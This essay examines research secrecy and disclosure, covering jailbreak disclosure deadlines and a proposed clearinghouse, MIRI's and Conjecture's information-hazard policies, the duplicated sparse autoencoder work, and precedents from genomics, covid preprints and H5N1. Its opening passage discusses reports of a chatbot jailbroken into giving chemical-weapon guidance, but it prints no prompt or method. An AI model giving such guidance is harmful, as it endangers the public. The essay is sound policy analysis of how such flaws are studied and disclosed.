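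The set period is the important part of the proposal. If researchers could speak only after a fix, a company could keep them quiet by maintaining that its work wasn't finished. The set period also solves a problem with ordinary deadlines. A responsible researcher would never publish a working weapons jailbreak, so nobody at the company would believe a threat to do so. A researcher could, however, carry out a threat to publish the date of the report, the flaw's severity and the company's response.

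In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreak reports, grade them, warn all affected companies and relevant government bodies at once, and help researchers publish after a limited embargo. It would also publish statistics on how long each company takes to fix jailbreaks. Nobody outside the companies can compile these figures today, so jailbreaks have no equivalent of Schoen's table of vendors.

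A clearinghouse's collection of working jailbreaks for the most capable models would attract thieves. Under the proposal, participating companies would fund the bounties, so the clearinghouse could become reluctant to publish figures that embarrass them. It would also need the authority to publish without a company's consent, as CERT/CC has, because otherwise companies could ignore it as easily as they ignore individual researchers. The two authors don't settle who would grant that authority or pay for the staff.

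Open-source developers have started something similar for ordinary software. In June 2026, about 20 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, which gives important projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). These companies have thus accepted a common process for flaws in software they use, but not yet for jailbreaks of their own models.

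FLARE-AI is the closest thing to a clearinghouse for reports of flaws in AI models. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released the open-source tool in July 2026 to send these reports into CERT/CC's existing process. Building on CERT/CC avoids the years a new organization would need to earn the trust of researchers and companies. But the project is still early and depends on AI companies choosing to engage with it, and CERT/CC may decline any report.

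If CERT/CC had accepted Barton-Cooper's report to xAI in October 2025 and applied its normal 45-day deadline, it would have published a notice by mid-December. It could have left out the prompt and still told the public that a commercial chatbot had given guidance on building a chemical weapon.

The same researchers could also borrow a technique from Anthropic's dashboard. For each flaw it plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code that is computed from the flaw's details and can't feasibly be reversed to reveal them. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic has not changed them. A researcher under embargo could post a hash on the day of a discovery and later prove priority without revealing any details in the meantime, if the NDA allowed it.

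## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's decision to keep research private

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then based in Berkeley, California, announced that it would keep most of its new research private, partly because ideas meant to make AI safe might also help others build dangerous AI sooner. Unlike Google DeepMind, MIRI had no product to protect, and it was restricting its own work rather than silencing outsiders, as AI companies do with people who report jailbreaks.

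### MIRI's reasons

MIRI had become known for published theory, such as logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. In 2017 it began a more practical program, in which its researchers wrote software to explore new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and direct than neural networks.

In *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, called the new policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific expected safety benefit.

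Soares used two comparisons to explain the danger of publishing. Interval arithmetic gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds on an answer, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, MIRI should publish them widely. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it when they invented the machine learning that can. Publishing discoveries of that kind could speed up dangerous AI years later, in a way nobody had foreseen. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind it would find, so Soares favored "potentially very long delays".

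He conceded that this argument is weaker if human-level AI is close, because developers would then have little time to turn a new theory into more powerful systems. In a 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers expected such AI within ten years, so by MIRI's own estimates the argument has weakened.

Soares also argued that secrecy helps people think. Researchers who had to consider whether each idea was safe to publish tended to avoid whole areas of thought. At retreats where everyone agreed to share nothing, they reported thinking more freely. This is plausible, but the evidence is researchers' accounts of their own thinking rather than a comparison of their work.

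The remaining reasons were that explaining half-formed ideas takes time and effort and, Soares thought, would benefit few outsiders. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed their contents into a few equations.

Soares expected substantial drawbacks, including less outside feedback and more difficulty hiring and raising money. He acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited, the more likely someone else was to duplicate its work, but he still expected research to go faster overall. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment useful if only because it would generate data on the consequences.

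### What followed

In December 2020, *2020 Updates and Strategy* (Bourgon, 2020) quoted Soares as saying that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the project or moved to different research.

MIRI published other work during these years. Bourgon singled out Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where every hypothesis considered may be false. Both came from programs that ran alongside the private project, and Bourgon warned that MIRI's public work was not representative of its research as a whole. The post described the failed project only in outline.

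MIRI then turned away from research as its main activity. Bourgon (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI would prioritize public communication and an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they had seen the public and politicians take their warnings more seriously than expected. One staff member dissented in a note to the post, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research.

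This history doesn't show whether secrecy helped or harmed MIRI's research, because MIRI changed its subject, the kind of people it hired and its publication policy within about two years, and the effects can't be separated. Soares didn't know whether the project had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Outside criticism might have exposed a flawed theory early, but it could hardly have made the problem easier. MIRI's leaders also thought that most of the field's published proposals would fail, so by their standards openness had not worked either.

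Outsiders can't tell whether the policy prevented harm, because they haven't seen enough of the withheld ideas to judge whether they were useless to AI developers or dangerous.

Accounts of conditions inside MIRI differ. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalls that researchers were told not even to ask colleagues what they were working on, and to talk instead to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. In a forum discussion, *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, she said she didn't believe MIRI's private research was as good as its earlier public work, but acknowledged that disillusionment might have biased her. Soares, her former employer, replied that many of her claims seemed rooted in truth but "weirdly distorted". Her recollections are of the period before the 2018 announcement, so they are weak evidence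 about the formal policy. If they are accurate, though, researchers at that time lacked the free discussion among colleagues that was supposed to be the main benefit of secrecy.

### The costs and the replies

Critics' most serious objection is that private work gets no outside correction. Soares replied that people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood its aims, so these readers weren't gaining much from publication. His reply doesn't answer the objection, because outside correction benefits the author, and a reader who misunderstands a theorem's purpose can still find a mistake in its proof.

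Funders also can't judge research that is kept from them. MIRI still raised money under the policy. It received about $6.4 million in roughly the first 50 weeks of 2020 and expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year. At the end of 2024, it had enough reserves for about two years (MIRI, 2024). These figures show that some donors trusted MIRI, but not that they could evaluate its research.

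Complaints continued in 2025, when a reader of MIRI's fundraising appeal asked for a breakdown of costs, and for at least the hours spent on any project too dangerous to describe. An employee replied that people somewhat overestimate how much MIRI withheld for fear of speeding up AI, and that this fear was not why it didn't publish full lists of its outputs and budget. If so, danger doesn't prevent MIRI from giving donors most of what the reader requested.

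Finally, newcomers may repeat a dead end that nobody has described. Soares invited outsiders who were working on the same problems to get in touch or join MIRI. That invitation helps an established researcher who knows whom to ask, but not a student in another country who has the same idea.

### Conjecture's three levels

MIRI withheld results by default, whether or not anyone thought them dangerous. The AI safety company Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) is narrower. It covers only information that could speed up the development of human-level AI, explicitly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company, and sorts projects into three levels.

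| Level | Who may know | What it takes to move the project down a level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Agreement of every project member and the company's coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as the whole company or another safety organization | Agreement of every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | – |

Any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable should start as secret. The reason for written lists is arithmetic. Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 employees has a 95 percent chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is

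0.95³⁰ = 21 percent

With five people instead of 30, it would be 77 percent. The calculation assumes that one person's leak doesn't make another's more likely.

Readers of the forum post announcing the policy worried about delays. One pointed out that the more people know a secret, the harder it becomes to release, because each of them has a veto. Another predicted that projects would finish months late while teams waited for the coordinator, and proposed time limits, such as two days to decide whether to add a collaborator. Conjecture planned to review its rules and access lists every quarter, but the policy sets no expiry date for secrets, so a project stays secret until somebody proposes a change. A fixed date for reconsidering each project would have put the burden of justification on those who want to keep it secret.

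Anthropic has described a more flexible approach, according to the forum thread *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public)*. The company weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and has a formal review for difficult cases. This avoids a blanket rule, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic weighs the two.

### Does interpretability research help the wrong people?

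Information hazards have been debated most actively in interpretability, where understanding how a network works could help someone control it or improve it. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (spring 2023), Soares argued that the field needed to grow and was not yet close to insights that would greatly advance AI. But he expected it to produce such insights before it made AI safe, and thought researchers would then have to share their work only within a trusted network.

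*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses a small example of interpretability research informing a more efficient language model design. The creators of H3, a design from December 2022, drew on Anthropic's research into how models pick up patterns from earlier text. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computing needed to relate its parts to one another in the standard design, but little more than doubles it in H3. One participant in the discussion replied that, as far as they knew, no advance inspired by interpretability had lasted once models grew larger.

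The essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives a less reassuring account of the record. It says the study of attention, the mechanism that relates the parts of a text, has led to numerous fundamental improvements to models, and it urges researchers to look for more. Its account differs partly because it counts informal analysis as interpretability.

Much of the disagreement is about whether people working on AI capabilities or people working on safety gain more from a shared insight. One participant in the H3 discussion expected the capabilities side to gain more, because it has far more people and probably an easier job. Another replied that a new method adds little for someone who already has several, but may greatly help someone who has none. I find this reply persuasive for general insights, but it does not cover a discovery that removes a bottleneck for AI developers.

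The pseudonymous commenter 1a3orn objected to closing the field because interpretability depends on software tools as well as insights, and tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain and fix things. 1a3orn would accept AI arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposed a compromise in which researchers would publish most work widely but first show a few trusted people any finding with high potential to advance AI. They also warned that a small number of publication decisions will probably account for most of the effect, so five harmless papers don't show that a major discovery would be harmless.

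In practice, the field publishes openly, and interpretability is the largest topic among the safety papers at the three big machine-learning conferences. The benefits are easier to identify than they were in 2023, when a participant in the H3 discussion could name only one new alignment method that had come from interpretability. In 2025 at least two teams studying emergent misalignment published ways to suppress the misbehavior by altering a model's internal activity. The evidence now favors publishing by default and holding back only specific findings, though forum writers were still citing Soares's warning in November 2025.

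### A test for a single finding

A researcher who has to decide about one finding can estimate the expected harm from releasing it, how soon others would find it anyway, and the value of outside checking. Withholding delays the harm only until someone else publishes, so

harm avoided = expected harm per month of earlier release × months until others publish

The researcher should weigh this against the value of other people's use and criticism over the same months. If others are likely to publish soon, both values are small, and the trouble of keeping a secret is a reason to publish. The examples in the table are invented.

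| Finding | Expected harm | Others would find it | Value of outside checking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety theory that didn't work | Low | In years, if ever | High | Publish |
| An account of how models store facts, which hints at faster training | Moderate | Within months | High | Show it to trusted reviewers, then publish |
| A method that cuts training costs tenfold | High | In years | Moderate | Withhold it, but let a few outsiders check it |

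The estimates will be rough, and beginners tend to set the first one too high. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, told Hobbhahn and Chan that an unsupervised first project is unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental advance in AI. Stephen Casper, another researcher they consulted, suggested asking the question earlier, since work too risky to publish is often not worth starting.

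MIRI's abandoned project looks most like the first row. Some MIRI staff still had hope for the underlying theory in 2020, which is a reason to be cautious about publishing the details. But Soares could not tell whether the theory, the execution or the problem itself was to blame, and outside researchers might be able to if MIRI published a general account of what it tried and where it got stuck.

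## Sparse autoencoders: the same method from two groups

In autumn 2023, two groups published the same method for making a neural network easier to interpret, 19 days apart. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* on September 15, and Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), on October 4. Critics of secrecy and delay often say that they cause duplicated work. This overlap is documented well enough to make a rough estimate of how much work duplication wastes.

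### The method

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because many of them respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this. It takes in the first network's internal activity, rewrites it as a list of "features", usually longer than the list of neurons, and reconstructs the original activity from that list. Training minimizes

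squared reconstruction error + α × total strength of the active features

The second term penalizes using many features at once, so the autoencoder learns to describe each piece of text with only a few. Many of these features have one recognizable meaning, such as apostrophes or Arabic script. If researchers set α too high, hardly any features activate, and if they set it too low, too many do.

### What each group knew

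| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests this general approach |
| Late 2022 | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge publish an interim report on sparse autoencoders |
| April 30, 2023 | Sharkey posts a short update |
| May 2023 | Anthropic announces that it is working on the problem |
| September 15, 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues post their preprint |
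| October 4, 2023 | Anthropic publishes its paper |

Neither group has given an exact start date, but both drew on *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022), an interim report from Conjecture. It showed that the method could recover known features from artificial data. The Conjecture team released the unfinished work so that others could build on it in parallel. Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, had commented on the report. When Sharkey (2023) posted *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, the team had found little time to continue.

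Others continued the work. Cunningham and a colleague repeated the experiment on artificial data, writing their own code because Conjecture's was proprietary, and Bricken repeated it at Anthropic. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Bricken's team announced that it was preparing a large study of related methods, credited Sharkey's group, and noted that sparse autoencoders were fragile and hard to tune.

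By autumn the two groups were reading each other's drafts. Cunningham and colleagues thanked Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to the Anthropic paper, and Anthropic thanked four of the other paper's five authors. Bricken and colleagues called the other project a "parallel investigation" and credited Sharkey's team with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still trying several approaches.

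### Where the results differed

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Two models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters | A one-layer model |
| Activity studied | Mainly the residual stream, which carries information between layers | A layer of 512 neurons |
| Samples used to train an autoencoder | 5–50 million | 8 billion |
| Additional test | Changing which name a model predicts by editing features | Comparing features in two separately trained models |

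Cunningham and colleagues found that features were easier to interpret than neurons, but the advantage nearly disappeared in the last layer. The autoencoder's reconstruction also lost information. When they replaced one layer's real activity with it, the 70-million-parameter model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

Anthropic showed that features recur across models. A typical feature in one model had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in a second model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Neel Nanda, who wasn't on the Anthropic team, reproduced the core results on an openly available model, and Anthropic published a summary of the replication with the paper.

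Sparse autoencoders are still widely used, but researchers have become less sure of them. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) conceded that the output of sparse autoencoders is hard to read, though the company's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them a valuable tool a month later. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported that they score about as well on standard quality measures for networks with random weights as for trained ones. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a feature reflects something the network learned.

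Some researchers now doubt that the method is needed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's activity as sparsely as an autoencoder's features. Two papers published 13 days apart in November 2026 argued for studying neurons directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire wrote *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic wrote *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger models need more neurons for each word or word fragment, even though those neurons are a smaller share of the total.

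### Waste and replication

Duplication is wasteful when two groups unknowingly run the same experiment and nobody learns anything from the second run. If the second result independently confirms the first, it is replication. The two 2023 papers contain almost no waste by this definition, because the groups knew about each other and studied different models.

A broader definition of waste includes effort spent on problems the other group had already solved. When Cunningham and colleagues applied their method to layers of neurons, many features "died", meaning they never activated. The group was still looking for a remedy when it posted the paper. Anthropic's remedy was to reset dead features periodically during training, but it didn't publish the details until October 4.

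The cost of the overlap can't exceed the cost of the cheaper project, because dropping that project would have removed the overlap. Computing was a negligible part of the cost, because one of Cunningham and colleagues' training runs took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. The table uses the Alignment Journal founders' estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000. The shares are guesses based on the contents of the two papers.

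| Part of the cheaper project | Assumed share | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New work, such as the larger models and the name-prediction test | One half | $25,000–$100,000 |
| Replication of the claim that features are easier to read than neurons | One third | $17,000–$67,000 |
| Waste on training problems that the other group had solved | One sixth | $8,000–$33,000 |

Doubling the assumed waste would bring it to $67,000 at most, which is modest for a result that a whole field took up.

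The replication was worth having, because Anthropic's paper covered only a one-layer model and its authors cited the other group's work as evidence that the method could work on larger ones. Some invented numbers show how much a confirmation can be worth. Suppose a reader gives the method an even chance of working beyond the first model. If it does work, a second group will confirm it 90 percent of the time, and if it doesn't, the second group will wrongly confirm it 30 percent of the time. After a confirmation, the reader's confidence should rise from 50 percent to

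0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75 percent

If the groups share a flawed test, a false confirmation becomes more likely. If its probability is 60 percent instead of 30, the reader's confidence should rise only to 60 percent. Both groups relied partly on language models to judge how interpretable their features were, and the later result on random networks suggests that such scores can mislead. The two papers are therefore weaker confirmation than two fully independent studies would be.

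### What losing a race costs in structural biology

Fear of being scooped makes researchers hide their work, which makes duplication more likely. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures how much scooped researchers lose. It studies biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require these researchers to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication, and the database usually keeps it hidden for two to six months. If two teams deposit the same structure before either deposit becomes public, each must have finished without seeing the other's result.

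Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 percent. If one project in each race counts as the original, the other 1,668 are duplicates, or 2.5 percent of all projects. That is a minimum, because it excludes teams that gave up before depositing anything.

| Outcome for a scooped project | Measured | Expected by surveyed biologists |
|---|---|---|
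| Chance of a rival publishing first after submission | 3% | 27% |
| Chance of still being published | 85% | 67% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 21% | 59% |

The scooped paper still gets about 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations. Most of the loss occurs because scooped papers appear in less prestigious journals. Among papers in the same journal, the difference is only 4 percent. The damage to careers lasts longer. Scooped scientists' later work receives 20 percent fewer citations, and novices' receives 34 percent fewer. Reputation also affects the split. A well-known laboratory that beats an unknown one gets 65 percent of the citations, while an unknown laboratory that beats a well-known one gets only 46 percent.

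In a companion study, Hill and Stein examined whether racing harms the work. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, they used facts available before the research began, such as the type of protein and earlier papers on it, to estimate how much recognition each structure would bring. Kellogg Insight (2025) reported that teams in the most competitive races deposited their structures two months sooner than teams working on less sought-after proteins, and did significantly lower-quality work.

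These numbers can't be applied directly to AI safety. A protein has one correct structure, so two teams can produce nearly identical papers, whereas the two autoencoder papers each had results that the other lacked. Also, 80 percent of the structural biologists surveyed said they rarely or never circulate a preprint. Safety researchers usually do, so they are more likely to learn of a rival while they can still change their project. Biologists who were scooped that early added structures and analyzed what the protein does, but they took 1.4 years longer to deposit their work than teams scooped later.

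The citation penalty is probably smaller in a field where researchers read papers before journals or conferences accept them. ICLR 2024 accepted the smaller group's paper, listed under Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, even though another group had the same method. But the incentive to rush may be stronger, because researchers can claim priority the day they post a preprint, before any peer review.

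### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The biologists in Hill and Stein's study overestimated the risk of being scooped, but AI agents may be making that fear more realistic. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reported that the company started work only on September 1, after its researchers heard rumors that others had solved two problems in the same set of prize questions. It used about 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars.

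Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been doing closely related work with Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had pursued a research direction it learned about from the two of them, and whether his private material in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had contributed. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor.

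OpenAI said it had not accessed either researcher's user data for the proof, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two approaches appeared to be different. But the company said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the researchers' use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely. Altman acknowledged that rumors about Anthropic's models had prompted the effort.

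Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI benefited from Buckmaster's ideas. But even by OpenAI's account, a rumor that a problem was within reach was enough to start a rival effort that finished in a week. Two to six months of secrecy, the usual interval at the Protein Data Bank, would leave time for many such efforts.

Buckmaster and Alpöge still had a result of their own. On November 20 they released a heavily AI-assisted proof that, unlike OpenAI's, needs no outside force acting on the fluid, as the mathematician Terence Tao described that month.

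Few safety projects are as exposed to copying as work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which was precisely stated, had an answer computers could check, and attracted a company willing to spend millions on it. An experiment that requires access to an unreleased model is much harder to copy. But the autoencoder experiments needed little computing, and agents could now repeat similar work quickly. Researchers may respond by publishing sooner. Or they may keep their work secret and avoid their rivals' AI tools, which would cause more duplication.

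### Measuring duplication in AI safety

AI safety has no well-known equivalent of Hill and Stein's count. Published papers aren't enough to produce one, because a team that abandons a project after being scooped usually leaves no record. Funders and training programs could supply the missing information by recording each project's question, start date, end date and staff time, and whether the team stopped because someone else had published. An independent researcher could then match projects by question and ask each team when it learned of the other. The wasted share would be

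staff time spent repeating work without knowing of it, with no useful confirmation ÷ total staff time

Conference submissions would give an easier but partial measure of how common late-stage races are. Papers submitted for the same deadline are often written without knowledge of one another, so researchers could count the near-identical pairs. The count would have to include rejected submissions, since a scooped paper may be more likely to be rejected.

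### Remedies

Early notes worked fairly well in the autoencoder case. Sharkey's interim report gave other researchers a method to build on, and Anthropic announced in a May note that a large study was coming. Such notes can also attract more people to the same idea, as the interim report did, but those people at least know about one another. The notes would have saved more effort if Conjecture had released its code and Anthropic had described its remedy for dead features as soon as it worked. Anthropic asked readers to treat its updates like remarks at a lab meeting, and this low standard makes the updates quick to write.

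Public lists of current projects would help people who don't know whom to ask. Each entry needs only a question, a contact and a date for the next update, which keeps abandoned projects from discouraging others indefinitely. But well-funded rivals can also use a public list to choose what to work on. After the Navier–Stokes dispute, that is a serious drawback for any problem that agents could solve in a week. A list shared only among funders would avoid most of that risk and still let them spot two grants for the same experiment.

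Preregistration means filing a plan for a study before running it. Its main purpose is to stop researchers from changing their hypothesis to fit the results, but a public registration also lets others see that the study is under way. Preregistration suits evaluations with a fixed set of tests better than exploratory work such as tuning an autoencoder, because researchers doing exploratory work can't say in advance what they will try.

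Publishing negative results helps other groups avoid repeating failures. Before settling on autoencoders, Anthropic spent considerable time training models that were supposed to have no superposition, and found that their neurons still responded to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues published an explanation with a small worked example, so other groups can skip that experiment. MIRI's brief outline of its failed private project is much less useful to other groups.

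Journals can also reduce the penalty for publishing second. Hill and Stein note that some now offer a grace period during which they still consider a scooped paper. In AI safety, a grace period of a few months would easily have covered both autoencoder papers, and it would give a team that sees a rival's preprint a reason to finish its checks before posting its own.

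## Rules from genome sequencing, influenza research and cryptography

The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's study can keep a finished structure hidden for months. Genome sequencers agreed in the 1990s to release their data within a day. Influenza researchers and cryptographers have faced the opposite problem, that publishing a result might help an attacker.

### Genome sequencing: release within a day

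In February 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read all of human DNA, met in Bermuda. They agreed that laboratories should automatically release any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 DNA letters, preferably within 24 hours, and that anyone could use the data for free.

The agreement was not legally binding, but the project's main funders enforced it. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, made rapid release a condition of their large sequencing grants, so a laboratory that withheld data risked losing its next grant. Five large centers did most of the sequencing, and anyone could check the public database to see what each had deposited. The centers released early data despite its gaps and errors, labeled each piece to show how finished it was, and replaced it as they improved it.

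Celera, a private company that competed with the public project to sequence the human genome, let academics see its data only under contract and charged companies for access. The public project later released the same genes, so Celera's restrictions on any gene lasted about two years at most. In 2013 the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that only Celera had sequenced with genes that were already public. Celera's genes led to 20 to 30 percent less research and product development, and the gap persisted after the genes became public.

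This is good evidence that a temporary restriction can do lasting damage, but it doesn't show that 24 hours is the right limit. Williams compared open data with data restricted by contract, and a monthly release might have worked almost as well as a daily one. In 2019 Williams and Bhaven Sampat found that patents on genes had, on average, no important effect on later research. A patent has to describe the invention publicly, while Celera's contracts controlled who could see the data. This difference suggests that restricting access to a result harms later research more than patenting it does.

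Because the sequencers released their data daily, other researchers could use it to publish before them. In January 2003, participants at a meeting in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, tried to fix this. Producers would keep releasing data immediately, but would also publish a description of their project and planned analysis. Users could work with the data freely if they cited the source and let the producers publish the first overall analysis. Nobody was responsible for punishing users who broke these conditions, though journal editors could reject their papers. According to the meeting's report, some users would misbehave, but the benefits of the system outweighed the harm.

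The Fort Lauderdale agreement set no end date for the data producers' claim to publish first, so a slow team could block others for years. ENCODE, a later project to catalog the working parts of the genome, gave its producers nine months from release, after which anyone could publish any analysis. A fixed period is better because users can plan around it.

The Bermuda rule would suit AI safety if a few funders paid for most of the work, the results came in a standard form, and raw results were harmless. The first condition doesn't hold at the AI companies, which pay for their own research, as Celera did. It holds better for evaluations funded by charities and governments, which could require grantees to post results by a fixed date. One day would be too short, because METR needs at least one to two weeks to run and check its tests, and raw transcripts can contain working jailbreaks. A two-week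 deadline, with unchecked results labeled as such, would keep most of the benefit.

The Fort Lauderdale rule is easier to adopt because it needs no funder, but it risks protecting work that nobody is doing, as the autoencoder case shows. If Sharkey's team had reserved its method for nine months after its interim report in late 2022, the claim would have lasted until about the time the two larger papers came out, even though the team had found little time to continue. A producer who stops work should lose the claim, even if the period has months left.

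### Covid-19 preprints

The covid-19 pandemic was a test of releasing findings quickly when doctors would act on them immediately. Fraser and colleagues counted more than 125,000 scientific articles on covid-19 released within ten months of the first confirmed case, over 30,000 of them preprints.

Brierley and colleagues compared early preprints with their journal versions, for papers that journals had published by the end of April 2020. The conclusions in the abstract had changed in 17.2 percent of the covid-19 papers and 7.2 percent of the others. Most changes made a claim somewhat stronger or weaker without altering the paper's findings.

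The sample makes preprints look better than they were, because it leaves out those that no journal had accepted by then, presumably including the worst ones. It may also make the journals look better than they were, because they were reviewing covid-19 papers in a hurry and could have missed errors that a slower review would have caught. Still, the figures show that readers who trusted an early preprint that later reached a journal would seldom have had to reverse their opinion.

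Releasing results early clearly saved lives in the case of dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. On June 16, 2020, researchers announced that the drug had reduced deaths among the sickest Covid-19 patients in a large British trial, and British hospitals could use it that day. The preprint followed on June 22 and the journal article on July 17, so waiting for the journal would have delayed the drug's use by a month.

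Fast publication did harm in the case of ivermectin, a drug for parasites. A preprint posted in November 2020 reported that it greatly reduced covid-19 deaths, and other researchers included the result in their summaries of the evidence. The preprint server withdrew the paper in July 2021, after a student found signs that the data were unreliable. Peer review did not reliably prevent this kind of failure. In May 2020 The Lancet published a peer-reviewed study that linked another drug, hydroxychloroquine, to higher death rates, and the World Health Organization (WHO) suspended part of a trial because of it. The journal retracted the study 13 days after publication, after independent auditors could not get access to the data.

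In both failures, people outside the review process found the problem by asking about the underlying data. Fast release is therefore safest for AI safety papers that come with data and code, as the emergent misalignment preprint did.

### Influenza: a request to leave out the details

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on how the H5N1 bird flu virus could become transmissible between mammals. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether journals should print the papers. The board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

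| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 20, 2011 | The US government announces the board's recommendation |
| January 20, 2012 | 39 influenza researchers announce a 60-day pause in such experiments |
| February 17 | A WHO meeting favors publishing both papers in full, after a delay |
| March 30 | The board reverses itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's |
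| May 2 | Nature publishes Kawaoka's paper |
| June 22 | Science publishes Fouchier's paper |
| January 23, 2013 | The researchers end their pause |

The board could only advise, and the government's request to the authors and journals was not binding, but the journals held the papers. In return, they asked for a system that would give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them. The Dutch government had more power than the board, because it could require Fouchier to get an export license before sending the revised paper abroad. It granted the license in April.

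Supporters of withholding the details feared that someone would make the virus deliberately, or that a careless laboratory would repeat the work and let the virus escape. They argued that a pandemic could kill millions of people, so even a small increase in its probability outweighed the benefit of publishing a few papers in full. Opponents answered that health officials needed the details to recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses and to prepare vaccines. They also pointed out that some of the information was already out, because Fouchier had described the work at a conference in September 2011 and other scientists had seen drafts.

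The board gave several reasons for changing its mind. The authors had clarified their papers, which now seemed less useful to an attacker than the board had thought. Board members had also heard new evidence, some of it confidential, about the research's benefits for monitoring the virus. And the government had found no workable way to share the details with only the right people, so the choice was between publishing everything and withholding the details from everyone. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they wanted.

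The dispute delayed Kawaoka's paper by about four and a half months and Fouchier's by about six, counting from the announcement in December. Those delays are moderate by the standards of journal publishing. The pause on experiments lasted 369 days instead of 60 because the researchers extended it until governments had settled on safety rules. The US government began a second pause in October 2014, when it stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and two other viruses. That pause had no set end date and lasted until December 2017.

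AI safety could use this approach only if someone could stop publication, as two journals could in 2011. An AI researcher can post a preprint or forum article in minutes, so a board would have to persuade each author or work through employers that already require approval before publication. The information would also have to still be secret when the board met, and the board would need a way to pass it to defenders. Warning defenders is easier in AI than in virology because a handful of companies run the most capable closed models and could receive a warning the same day.

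Unlike MIRI and Conjecture, which judged the danger of their own ideas, the influenza board had the advantage of members who hadn't done the research. Its votes and some of its reasons also became public, so critics could dispute them.

### Lattice cryptography: two weeks with outside experts

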